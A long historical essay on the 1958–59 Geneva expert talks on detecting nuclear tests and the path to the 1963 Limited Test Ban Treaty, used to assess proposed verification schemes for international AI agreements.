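# The path to the nuclear test ban and how AI agreement-making differs from it

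## What the test-ban comparison claims

A nuclear test ban is an agreement not to carry out nuclear explosions, in some or all environments. In 1958, scientists from the two Cold War blocs met in Geneva and agreed on methods for detecting nuclear tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the first test-ban treaty. Some AI researchers, along with others who want treaties on artificial intelligence, take this history as a precedent. The strongest form of their argument is that governments that distrusted each other could not agree to stop testing while neither could tell whether the other had stopped. Scientists from both sides worked out how to tell, and a treaty followed. The United States and China, they say, now distrust each other over AI in much the same way, so AI scientists from the two countries should work out how to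 detect a breach of agreed rules, which would prepare the way for a treaty.

One version of the claim gives the credit to talks among scientists. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Their statement, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, said that scientific and governmental coordination in the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity must coordinate again. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning and a founder of the group, cited the talks between American and Soviet scientists in an interview that Meaghan Tobin reported in The New York Times that September. Gardels refers to the test ban itself in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He credits the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of Eastern and Western scientists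 that began in 1957, with influencing the 1963 treaty and several later agreements, and he presents the AI dialogues as a similar exchange.

In the other version of the comparison, instruments made agreement possible. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, says sixty years of nuclear agreements came about "largely because of technology", since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. The engineering firm Amodo writes "We've done this before" in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It cites Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites. Both came after the Geneva talks of 1958, and the second came twenty-five years after the treaty, so they are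 better precedents for building instruments than for how talks led to the treaty.

That sequence has four steps:

1. **1957.** Disarmament talks reached an impasse. Western governments would accept a halt to testing only together with other measures, and the Soviet government wanted the halt by itself.
2. **July and August 1958.** Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva and reached agreed conclusions on detection, as Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, recounted for American intelligence officers.
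3. **October 1958 to 1963.** Diplomats negotiated. Their first conference ended in January 1962 with no treaty, and talks continued elsewhere.
4. **August 1963.** The three governments signed a treaty that left underground tests out. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), they settled for this after failing to agree on the number of on-site inspections.

The supporters have the order of events right, but the last step can be read in two ways. The experts' work may have made the treaty possible, or the governments may have got a treaty by dropping the part of the problem that the experts had not solved. Daley (2026) leans towards the second reading in *Proving the Negative*. He points out that the treaty excluded the one category of test that needed intrusive checks, and he recommends the episode as required study for anyone designing limits on AI.

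### Testing and verification

States test nuclear devices to learn whether a design works, how large its yield is (the energy released, in kilotons of TNT) and what the explosion does to its surroundings. A test ban therefore makes new designs harder to develop and trust, but it does not remove existing weapons. The Arms Control Association counts more than 2,050 nuclear tests by eight states. The United States conducted over half of them, and the Soviet Union conducted 715.

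Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a technical overview from 2025, defines it in much the same way for AI. Nuclear verification comes in two forms, and Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, observes that AI writers often conflate them. In the first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's civilian nuclear programme is not supplying a weapons programme. In the second, which is used for test bans, states that have agreed on limits check each other.

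A government can check on another remotely with its own satellites and seismometers, which arms controllers call national technical means. It can also send inspectors, which can be very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Uppsala University, 2026).

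Researchers disagree about how much this history depended on technology. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for each type of nuclear treaty. These systems caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Weaker earlier systems missed some, so good instruments mattered. Panda, however, argues that the main obstacles to robust verification were political, both domestic and international, and expects the same for AI. The two findings are compatible, since a system can work very well once governments have agreed to it. But Panda's point counts against the version of the comparison in which better sensors bring about the agreement.

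### Official experts and private ones

The two governments chose the scientists who met in 1958, set their question and wanted an answer by a deadline. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* that May, Eisenhower (1958) proposed that each side choose experts for their special competence, so that they would reach "scientific, not political, conclusions". Both governments reserved their own positions on disarmament, whatever the experts might find. Meetings held on these terms are official expert talks.

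In Track II dialogue, by contrast, participants may have close links to their governments, but everyone understands that they are speaking in a personal capacity (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023, *International AI safety dialogues*). The Pugwash conferences were Track II dialogues, as are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The distinction between personal and official capacity is not always clear. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expect the same of Chinese participants in AI dialogues.

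A government has to respond to a technical report it commissioned, but it can ignore a Track II statement. Participants in Track II meetings have to reach officials themselves, and they sometimes do. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Guest and colleagues claim only that such meetings may be a stepping stone towards treaties and that expert networks "seem to have been helpful" in nuclear arms control. The strong form of the comparison needs more than that. Its supporters mostly cite past and present Track II meetings, but the step before the 1963 treaty in the four-step sequence was official.

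### What there is to limit in AI

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and inference is running the finished model each time someone uses it. Both need compute, meaning specialised chips and the work they do. That work is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

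If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of a draft AI treaty, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats used for training. At full speed it would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the limit. A thousand of them would need about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak. Training runs this large need many chips to finish in a practical time, which is why people who look for something to monitor in AI usually choose data centers.

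A large training run, like a nuclear test, is a conspicuous step in development that a treaty could limit without touching what already exists. But a test produces knowledge about a design, and the state must still build the weapons, whereas a training run produces the model itself, as a file that its owner can copy. Daley notes that if monitors detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened but get no warning. He adds that some models now gain abilities from extra computation during inference, without a new training run, so a treaty that limited only training could miss part of what it was meant to prevent. Amodo wants to make it possible to check, among other things, that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training. This would help to enforce a limit on training but would not show that all inference is harmless.

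### What researchers have done with the analogy

The test-ban comparison is part of a wider practice of drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. It sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. It does not treat test bans separately. The IAEA is the favourite institutional model, though most authors who discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium and changes faster, private companies lead the work, and no event has united opinion about the danger as Hiroshima did.

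Verification is the most common difficulty across the proposals for institutions and agreements. Several authors would address it by controlling advanced chips roughly as states control fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, whose work on governing compute Hatz discusses, concede that this comparison also has limits. Chips give off no radiation, and the release of a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

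Hatz's central argument is that much of the nuclear analogy's value does not depend on similarity, whereas critics usually object that the two technologies are too different for one to guide the other. Analysts can use concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence and stability, to state precisely how an AI rivalry differs from a nuclear one. The history also makes radical proposals possible to discuss, because governments once took such proposals seriously. It provides warnings as well. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This suggests that a rival will refuse an AI scheme that locks in the leader's advantage, whether or not chips resemble uranium. It is also useful to learn that a policy that succeeded in the nuclear case would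 fail for AI because of some difference between the two.

This is a good answer to the blanket objection, with some limits that Hatz acknowledges. There was only one nuclear age, so nobody can test how it would have gone if one factor had been different. Hatz also included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations from it, so her review shows what researchers use the analogy for, but not how often their lessons are right. The analogy is still disputed. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, while LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, regard domestic AI governance as the harder and more urgent task and think it should come before international frameworks.

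The differences between the test ban and an AI agreement are informative only if we know why the test ban worked. If reliable detection made the 1963 treaty possible, then the difficulty of detecting AI violations nearly invalidates the comparison. If the governments mainly needed a bargain both could accept, and found one by leaving out what they could not check, then that difficulty matters less, and it makes sense to look for an AI bargain that does the same.

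### Five questions for any such agreement

To monitor an agreement, inspectors need a prohibited act that they can recognise. A nuclear explosion is a physical event with a time and a place, but "dangerous AI" is not an event. Daley therefore uses a narrow case, an undeclared training run above a set amount of computation. Such a run is a definite act, but it is a proxy for the danger people fear, and better algorithms can change how much capability a given amount of computation produces.

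The next question is whether the other side could detect a violation, and from where. Baker describes how distant sensor stations can pick up the sound waves and particles that nuclear tests send out. A former employee of the test-ban monitoring organisation in Vienna, interviewed in Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025), thinks that AI-guided weapons in use have no comparable forensic signature. Large training runs are easier to detect because data centres and their power supplies are visible, but an observer can't tell from the building what the chips inside are computing. Baker thinks that observers could check this for training on thousands of specialised chips, if engineers first develop ways to inspect the hardware without exposing secrets.

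Letting inspectors look for hidden tests also exposed a state to spying, and both governments knew it. In AI, the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. Daley lists what a monitor checking one training run there might learn, including how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks lie. Better analysis helps monitors find violations, but it also lets them learn more from data that shows none.

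A treaty can be clear, checkable and cheap to monitor and still attract no signatories, so the comparison must also consider whether both sides gained from restraint. Daley calls the analogy between AI and arms control "methodological, not strategic" for this reason. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, with each side able to destroy the other. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have little reason to accept even good monitoring, while the country behind would have strong reason to propose it. Nobody knows whether a lead would last, and the countries' beliefs about this may matter more than whether it is true.

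Eisenhower hoped that technical experts would reach conclusions free of politics. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) shows that Soviet and American scientists at a technical conference instead divided along national lines over what instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to handle data. Choosing the delegates is also political. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), when American and Chinese officials first met in Geneva to discuss AI, in 2024, the United States brought technical experts and China sent specialists in foreign policy.

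## The expert talks of 1958 and 1959

For more than a decade before 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union had disagreed over whether an arms agreement or the means of checking it should come first. American negotiators thought an agreement without controls was worthless, while their Soviet counterparts wanted to ban the bomb and work out the controls afterwards. President Eisenhower hoped that scientists could help resolve this disagreement. On 28 April 1958, he wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, asking why technical experts could not agree on what each country would need to detect the other breaking a promise to stop testing. Diplomats could then negotiate from a shared understanding of what was feasible. In a passage quoted by Barth, Eisenhower also argued that a treaty could begin to operate very soon after ratification because the practical work would already be done.

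Khrushchev had turned down a similar offer six days earlier. He argued that monitoring a test ban did not require international controls, that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed to stop testing, and that studying the problem would only cause delay. His point about the experts was reasonable. Scientists can estimate how likely a monitor is to detect a test of a given size, but only governments can decide what likelihood is good enough.

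The United States also made its offer to compete with the Soviet Union for public opinion. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to follow. The United States was about to begin a large series of its own. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which drew on interviews with most of the American scientists in the later talks, found that officials wrote Eisenhower's letters mainly to influence public opinion and made no plan for what to do if Khrushchev accepted. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought Khrushchev almost certainly would not accept. Khrushchev turned down the offer in the letter of 8 April. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Dulles and Eisenhower discussed by telephone that day whether the letter's wording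 meant that they were willing to have technical studies of a test suspension. The State Department sent the letter of 28 April without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons development. Both opposed a test ban on its own.

Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, "in spite of our serious doubts", as Time reported that month. American officials could only guess at his reasons. The Soviet Union had completed its own tests, and a ban would stop the American ones. A ban might also keep nuclear weapons away from Germany and China. Eisenhower had now proposed technical studies specifically for a test suspension, which suggested he might give up his demand for a larger disarmament package. If so, each side had gained something before any scientist reached Geneva, because the Americans would get controls discussed first and the Soviets would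 get a test ban discussed by itself.

### Choosing and instructing the scientists

The White House chose three American delegates whose opinions on a test ban roughly balanced. Ernest Lawrence, who directed a weapons laboratory in California, opposed a ban. The physicist Robert Bacher was mildly in favour. James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had a reputation for neutrality and led the Western side. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller, the physicist who argued most forcefully for more testing, but met so much resistance that he withdrew the suggestion. This balancing of opinions suggests that the administration did not expect the work to be purely scientific.

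Yevgeni Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet scientists. Their panel also included Semen Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could plainly see that he had a large part in deciding the Eastern position. The American delegation had no diplomats among its members and only junior ones among its advisers.

Dulles told reporters that the American scientists had complete authority to treat the matter as "purely scientific" and that he did not expect them to need political guidance. But they had a few instructions, including that any control system must eventually cover mainland China, where the Soviet Union might otherwise test in secret. Since the United States did not recognise the communist government there, the scientists could not mention China and had to insist on a "worldwide" system. The British government told its scientists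 to do all they could to help the two sides agree.

Nobody told the American delegation how large a test the United States could tolerate missing. This was the most important number in the design, because no practical network would detect every small explosion. That spring a working group of the National Security Council, led by the physicist Hans Bethe, had reported that a practical system could detect and identify Soviet and Chinese tests except for some small underground ones. Bethe presented these findings to the full council in April. Jacobson and Stein report that its members spent about forty minutes on how a ban would affect the military balance and about five on detection. The administration then left the choice of threshold to the delegation.

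### Methods for each environment

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. The delegates spent the first days arguing about the agenda, because the Soviet side wanted a commitment to end testing if the talks succeeded. After a short recess, apparently to get new instructions, the Soviet side gave way and the technical work began. The scientists looked for a physical trace that an explosion would leave in each place where a country might test.

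| Place of the explosion | Evidence | The experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower atmosphere | Pressure waves in the air, radioactive debris, radio signals | A good chance of detecting and identifying tests down to 1 kiloton |
| Ocean | Sound waves in the water, debris | Small explosions are detectable as far as 10,000 kilometres away |
| Underground | Seismic waves | Identification is usually possible at 5 kilotons, but seldom at 1 |
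| Above 30 to 50 kilometres | Gamma rays and neutrons reaching satellites, light, changes in the upper atmosphere | Several promising methods, none recommended for lack of experience |

Natural events can mimic most of these signals. Meteors and volcanic eruptions also produce pressure waves, and beyond 1,000 kilometres the radio signal from an explosion is hard to tell from that of lightning. Only radioactive debris is conclusive evidence of a nuclear explosion, so the scientists wanted each control post to use several methods together.

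The Soviet scientists generally argued from theory that detection was easy, and the Western scientists argued from measurements that it was harder. In one case described by Scoville, who advised the American delegation, the Soviet side had calculated how far away stations could detect the pressure waves from an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists compared these figures with more than 200 observations of actual tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted the shorter ranges with minor changes.

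Agreement on debris took longer because the best way to collect it was by aircraft. A plane could gather samples two to five days after an explosion, while ground posts had to wait five to twenty days for fallout. But a plane that collects dust can also take photographs, and the Soviet delegation insisted for weeks that ground posts were enough. It eventually accepted flights over national territory, provided that the country being overflown supplied the aircraft and set the route in advance, with foreign observers on board. The Western scientists sent only this wording to Washington for approval.

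Neither side would reveal how well its own detection network worked, which limited what either could prove. Late in the conference Fedorov said that the Soviet Union had detected thirty-two explosions in the current American series in the Pacific, although the Americans had announced only fourteen. The Americans had planned thirty-two, but two had failed. The Western scientists concluded that the Soviet figure must not have come from the detection methods under discussion, but perhaps from listening to American communications.

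### One explosion and 170 control posts

Underground tests were the hardest problem because earthquakes happen all the time. To tell explosions from earthquakes, seismologists relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first movement at every station is a push away from the source. An earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so one clear pull is enough to rule out an explosion. The experts agreed that at least five stations around an event had to receive a signal strong enough to show the direction of this first movement. The system would thus work mainly by identifying earthquakes, and any event it could not identify as an earthquake would remain a possible test.

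To decide how far apart the stations could be, the scientists had to know how strong a signal an explosion of a given yield would send. Their only data from a deep underground nuclear explosion came from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton shot that the United States had fired in Nevada in September 1957 to find out whether it could test some weapons without fallout. Few special instruments were in place. Most of the stations that detected the shot were within about 650 miles. The most distant was about 2,350 miles away in Fairbanks, Alaska, and its staff probably would not have noticed the signal without advance notice of the test. Investigators on the ground needed more than two months to find radioactive material, even though they knew exactly where the bomb had gone off. The Soviet scientists wanted to add theory and data from chemical explosions, and the final estimates were a compromise, more optimistic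 than the original American ones but still consistent with the Rainier data.

Fedorov proposed a network of 100 to 110 posts. By a Western estimate, it would identify 5 per cent of 1-kiloton underground explosions, 50 per cent of 5-kiloton ones and 90 per cent of 20-kiloton ones. Two young American physicists then calculated that identifying 90 per cent of 1-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. Neither side would accept the other's network. On 5 August the British physicist William Penney presented a third design, which raised the threshold to about 5 kilotons. It needed 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, and would recognise about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes of that size as natural.

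Fisk suggested a report that listed the strengths and weaknesses of all three systems and left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would accept only a report with a single system. Fisk tried hard to find out whether Washington considered the risk in Penney's design acceptable, but could not get an assurance. On 11 August the physicists and seismologists agreed to recommend the design anyway, which settled how large a secret test the superpowers might be able to hide.

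The agreed system would put 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with about thirty specialists. Each year, there would still be 20 to 100 earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more that nobody could distinguish from explosions without a site visit. The experts accepted such visits in principle but wrote little about how they would work, which left much for the diplomats to dispute later.

Before the conference, many of the American delegates suspected that the Soviet government wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville thought the conference had refuted this. He argued that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive system, whereas the Soviets had kept pressing for one that worked at 1 kiloton. But the network they proposed would have missed nearly all underground tests of that size, which weakens his argument. Their acceptance of foreign staff, observers on aircraft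 and inspections is more persuasive, because the Soviet state disliked these measures and had resisted them.

The conference ended on 21 August. In a text published by the United Nations as *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958), the scientists declared "a workable and effective control system" technically feasible, within stated limits. The next day Eisenhower offered to begin treaty negotiations on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year once the negotiations started. The talks had therefore helped start negotiations, which is part of what their supporters credit them with, but the diplomats would have to base a treaty on figures extrapolated from one small explosion.

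### New data from Nevada

The United States kept testing until the day before the negotiations opened. Two of its underground shots that October, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, gave seismologists useful new measurements. The signals were weaker than they had expected.

Seismologists express the size of an earthquake or explosion as a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional unit means ten times as much ground motion. At the time of the conference they had put Rainier at 4.25 by averaging the readings of stations that recorded it and ignoring three nearby stations that had recorded nothing. When Logan and Blanca went off, the stations that had recorded Rainier gave unusually high readings again, evidently because of their locations. Averaging seventeen stations gave 4.4 for Logan and 4.8 for Blanca, and the Americans recalculated Rainier as 4.06.

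Two Soviet scientists pointed out in Pravda that a correction of 0.19 is well within the error of plus or minus 0.4 that seismologists attached to such measurements. The correction still had large consequences, because small earthquakes are far more common than bigger ones. If a 5-kiloton test looks like a smaller earthquake than people had supposed, many more earthquakes resemble it. The Americans also found that the first push from an explosion was fainter than they had assumed. If background noise hides that push, an observer may mistake the next swing of the needle, which goes the other way, for the first, and so take the explosion for an earthquake. The Americans now thought that the signal had to be three times as strong as the noise, rather than twice as strong, as the experts of 1958 had assumed.

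In January 1959 the American delegation told the diplomats in Geneva that the yearly number of unidentified earthquakes at 5 kilotons and above was at least ten times the earlier estimate. An American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner later estimated the number at 1,500, compared with 20 to 100 in the experts' report. The panel thought existing technology could reduce the number to 300, chiefly by using a hundred seismometers at each post instead of ten and by analyzing more of the signal than its first movement.

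Tsarapkin, who now led the Soviet delegation, suspected that the Americans were trying to wreck the conference or open his country to spies. The West had proposed to inspect every unidentified event of 5 kilotons or more, so more unidentified earthquakes meant more foreigners on Soviet soil. He insisted that the 1958 report was the agreed basis for the negotiations and that science would make detection easier in time. The American officials also had an awkward choice, because they expected the findings to become known and thought Congress would not ratify a treaty if they had suppressed them. The Soviet side refused to let scientists discuss the matter for most of the year, but agreed in November.

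### Two formulas for the same explosions

Technical Working Group 2 met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December 1959. Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations, and Penney led a small British one. The Americans wanted to update the 1958 estimates. Fedorov treated the 1958 report almost as a legal text and argued that the new results did not justify changing it.

The Soviet scientists first objected to the equipment. American stations had used seismographs designed by Hugo Benioff of the California Institute of Technology, which the Soviet scientists said did not meet the specifications agreed in 1958. The two sides then discovered that the English and Russian versions of the report differed, and that each side could read the text as describing its own country's instruments. The Americans had a seismograph built to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma on 9 December beside one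 like those used in Nevada. Within eight hours a small earthquake allowed a comparison, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading was clearly worse at showing the first movement. Despite this direct comparison, the Soviet scientists went on rejecting the Nevada data because the instruments did not match the specification exactly.

They also disputed which measurements to use. The readings for a single explosion varied widely from station to station. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out two Californian stations with very low readings and all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered magnitudes unreliable. This produced an average magnitude of 5.1 for Blanca, compared with the American 4.8. Carl Romney, the American seismologist who had led the evaluation of the data, replied that there was no seismological reason to drop these stations.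 The mathematician John Tukey attacked Riznichenko's statistical methods and accused him of distorting the numbers.

With a magnitude for each explosion, the two sides could look for a general rule connecting magnitude with yield. Barth gives both results. In these formulas M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base ten:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

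| Yield | US magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The two lines meet at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was about small tests. The Soviet scientists had left the smaller explosions out of their calculation and recalculated some of the magnitudes. The smallest explosions had weak signals, which pull the lower end of the line down. Leaving them out makes the line flatter, so it predicts a stronger signal from a 1-kiloton test.

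The yield a monitor infers from a given signal depends on the formula used. An underground explosion of magnitude 4.35 has a yield of 5 kilotons by the American formula and about 1.7 by the Soviet one. A network that can reliably identify all events above magnitude 4.2 can be used to verify a ban down to 1 kiloton by the Soviet formula, but only down to about 3.5 kilotons by the American one.

The two sides disagreed even more about the number of earthquakes. In 1958 the scientists had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised this estimate to 25,000, while the Soviets lowered it to 7,400 and then, in their final report, to 3,000. A network would have to sort through more than eight times as many earthquakes under the American estimate as under the final Soviet one, though most would never require a visit.

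The formulas explain part of this gap. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. A difference of 0.55 should then change the count by a factor of about 3.5, which is close to the ratio between 25,000 and 7,400. The further drop to 3,000 must have another cause, such as a different conversion between magnitude scales or a different count of small earthquakes. Either is plausible. The several magnitude scales in use did not quite agree, and the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who took part in the talks, told Congress in 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He thought the uncertainty in extending these records to the whole world was larger than the entire change caused by the new data, and that Americans had probably made too much of that change.

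The split along national lines that Barth describes was less clear for the British. Jacobson and Stein note that the British report agreed with the American one in most respects, but not on magnitudes or the number of equivalent earthquakes. So a close ally with access to the same evidence was unconvinced by the American figures that the Soviets attacked hardest. This suggests that the data left real room for disagreement and that the American figures were not simply facts the Soviets refused to accept, though it does not make the Soviet figures right.

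### Decoupling

While the diplomats argued about Logan and Blanca, American scientists had found a problem that most of them considered much worse. After the 1958 conference, Teller asked colleagues at his California laboratory and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, to look for ways to hide a test. Some of their ideas were fanciful, such as a container that would expand like a lung. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, re-examined the simpler idea of setting off the bomb in a very large hole.

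When a bomb explodes in tightly packed rock, it crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure has spread out by the time it reaches the walls. The rock stays within its elastic limit, giving slightly and springing back, so much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" of the explosion from the ground could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300.

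A factor of 300 is about 2.5 units of magnitude, more than four times the largest difference in the table above. Under the American formula, a decoupled 10-kiloton test would look like an ordinary explosion of 33 tons, and a 300-kiloton test like one of 1 kiloton. No improvement then expected in seismographs would make up for that.

The obvious reply was that nobody could dig such a hole. For 10 kilotons, the theory called for a spherical cavity 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground, with a volume of nearly 700,000 cubic metres. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so a 300-kiloton test would need thirty times as much. The excavators would also have to dispose of the rock secretly. Many scientists who accepted the theory doubted that a country could use it in practice, or would think the result worth the cost. But the Americans had learned that petroleum companies already stored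 their products in large underground cavities, and they brought an engineer to Geneva who had studied the question, though the working group never discussed the question.

Bethe favoured a test ban, and at the 1958 conference he had presented a paper arguing that a cavity could not muffle an explosion in this way. When Latter showed his work to the president's science advisers in January 1959, Bethe accepted it, and he later estimated that the reduction might reach a factor of 700. At Geneva he presented the theory together with Latter, who opposed a ban, and admitted that his own earlier calculations were "not correct". The delegation had a tactical reason to choose him, since the Soviets could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of the treaty, but he had no political reason to want the theory to be true. In a 1961 essay that still argued for an end to testing, he wrote that the task had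 left him "deeply embarrassed" because it implied that the Soviets might cheat on a massive scale.

According to Bethe, the Soviet scientists looked stunned. One argued that a cavity would make no real difference to the signal, and another that it might even strengthen it. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help end weapons tests or to prevent that. Barth writes that the Soviets rejected the theory as speculation, but Jacobson and Stein report that after informal meetings the Soviets accepted the calculations and denied only that anyone had shown the method to work. British experiments with small charges of TNT tended to support Latter's theory. The first explosion in an American series to test it took place on 17 December, the day before the working group broke up, too late for the scientists to discuss it.

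Bethe's conduct counts against the view that these scientists simply calculated whatever suited their politics. He agreed with Latter about the physics even though they disagreed about whether a ban was desirable. No Soviet scientist dissented in the same way, but this is hard to interpret. Barth points out that the records of the meetings contain no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, and their government also had more ways of punishing dissent.

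### Who has to prove what

The last item on the agenda was a set of rules for deciding which events justified an on-site inspection. The Soviet draft would have cleared an event of suspicion on fairly modest evidence. The Americans reckoned it would have classed both Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Under the American draft, an event stayed suspicious until there was good evidence that it was natural. Fedorov complained that this left most earthquakes in the world open to inspection. The Americans agreed, but said that nothing better was possible with what was then known.

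The core of the disagreement was which mistakes to risk, and more data would have removed only part of it. Any rule for sorting faint signals will sometimes let a test pass as an earthquake and sometimes send inspectors to an earthquake. Better instruments make both mistakes rarer, but at any given level of technology a government can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. The United States mainly feared missing a test, while the Soviet Union mainly feared the inspectors. Scientists from each country chose cautious assumptions about the mistake that worried their own government.

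They did not need detailed orders to do so. Jacobson and Stein infer that the Soviet delegation had instructions not to agree to anything that implied more posts or inspections, or that would make a ban look harder to monitor than it had in 1958. The Americans had broad terms of reference and set many of their limits themselves. Fisk said they had tried to be as careful and conservative as possible. This sometimes led them to take odd positions. Bethe argued, for example, that the working group knew more about instruments than the experts of 1958 had, but that the future control commission would know no more than the working group. The Americans also had studies suggesting that an inspection team would probably fail to find radioactive debris from a hidden test. They put the studies on the record but chose not to stress them.

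The talks took place under conditions that were unusually good for technical agreement. The prohibited act was clear, and instruments on other continents could record the waves it produced. The scientists shared a discipline, several had known each other for years, and by the end they were looking at many of the same seismograms. Yet they agreed on little except ways to improve the instruments. If AI experts from rival countries start with a vaguer prohibited act and a weaker signal, there is no reason to expect their governments' interests to affect their judgement less.

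The scientists agreed in 1958, when they had data from one underground explosion, but failed to agree in 1959, when they had more. A likely reason is that the stakes had changed. In 1958 the report committed nobody to a treaty, and many of the Western scientists did not realise until late in the conference that diplomats would negotiate from it. By the end of 1959, every adjustment to a seismic magnitude clearly meant more foreign inspectors or more undetected tests.

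The working group could produce only a brief procedural report. It attached the agreed list of technical improvements and a separate statement from each of the three delegations. When the diplomats received the report on 19 December, Fedorov attacked the American scientists' integrity, and several of the Americans feared that the talks had damaged their friendships with Soviet colleagues. The American government had still not decided how large a hidden test it could tolerate. Jacobson and Stein think the working group appealed to Washington partly because officials who disagreed about a ban could put off that decision while the scientists studied the question.

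## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

On 31 October 1958, American, Soviet and British diplomats met in Geneva to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, which would cover every environment. They had the experts' report from that summer, which laid out a network of control posts, and their governments had agreed to stop testing during the talks. The treaty that the three governments signed almost five years later did not provide for any control posts.

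### The testing moratorium

All three countries hurried through a last series of tests that autumn. Eisenhower had offered to stop testing for a year. He later extended the pause to the end of 1959, then declared it over but promised to announce any new American test in advance. Even so, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, none of the three tested again until September 1961. No international body policed the pause. Jacobson and Stein think it lasted partly because ending it would have required a positive decision in Washington, which the administration did not want to make in an election year.

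The diplomats came closest to a treaty in the spring of 1960. In February the Americans had proposed to ban underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75, along with all tests in the air and under water, and tests in space as far out as anyone could detect them. Because the limit was a magnitude, the two sides did not have to agree on how strong a signal a bomb of a given size produces. By the formulas of December 1959, magnitude 4.75 meant about 13 kilotons to the Americans and about 7 to the Soviets, but both could read the magnitude from a seismograph. The Soviet government accepted this approach on condition that nobody tested below the limit for some years while scientists studied how to detect smaller explosions. A summit in Paris in May was to settle the length of that pause and the number of on-site inspections. But early that month Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy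 plane over Soviet territory, and the summit collapsed.

Even the joint research required verification. The Americans wanted to set off small nuclear explosions to improve their seismology, and the Soviet delegation suspected these would be weapons tests in disguise. In July 1960 the United States offered to draw the devices from a pool of outdated weapons that all three countries could open and examine. This would have shown Soviet scientists secrets that the United States withheld from most of its allies. The Soviet delegate called the offer a step forward but would not contribute any weapons to the pool. The United States would not create the pool alone and postponed the explosions.

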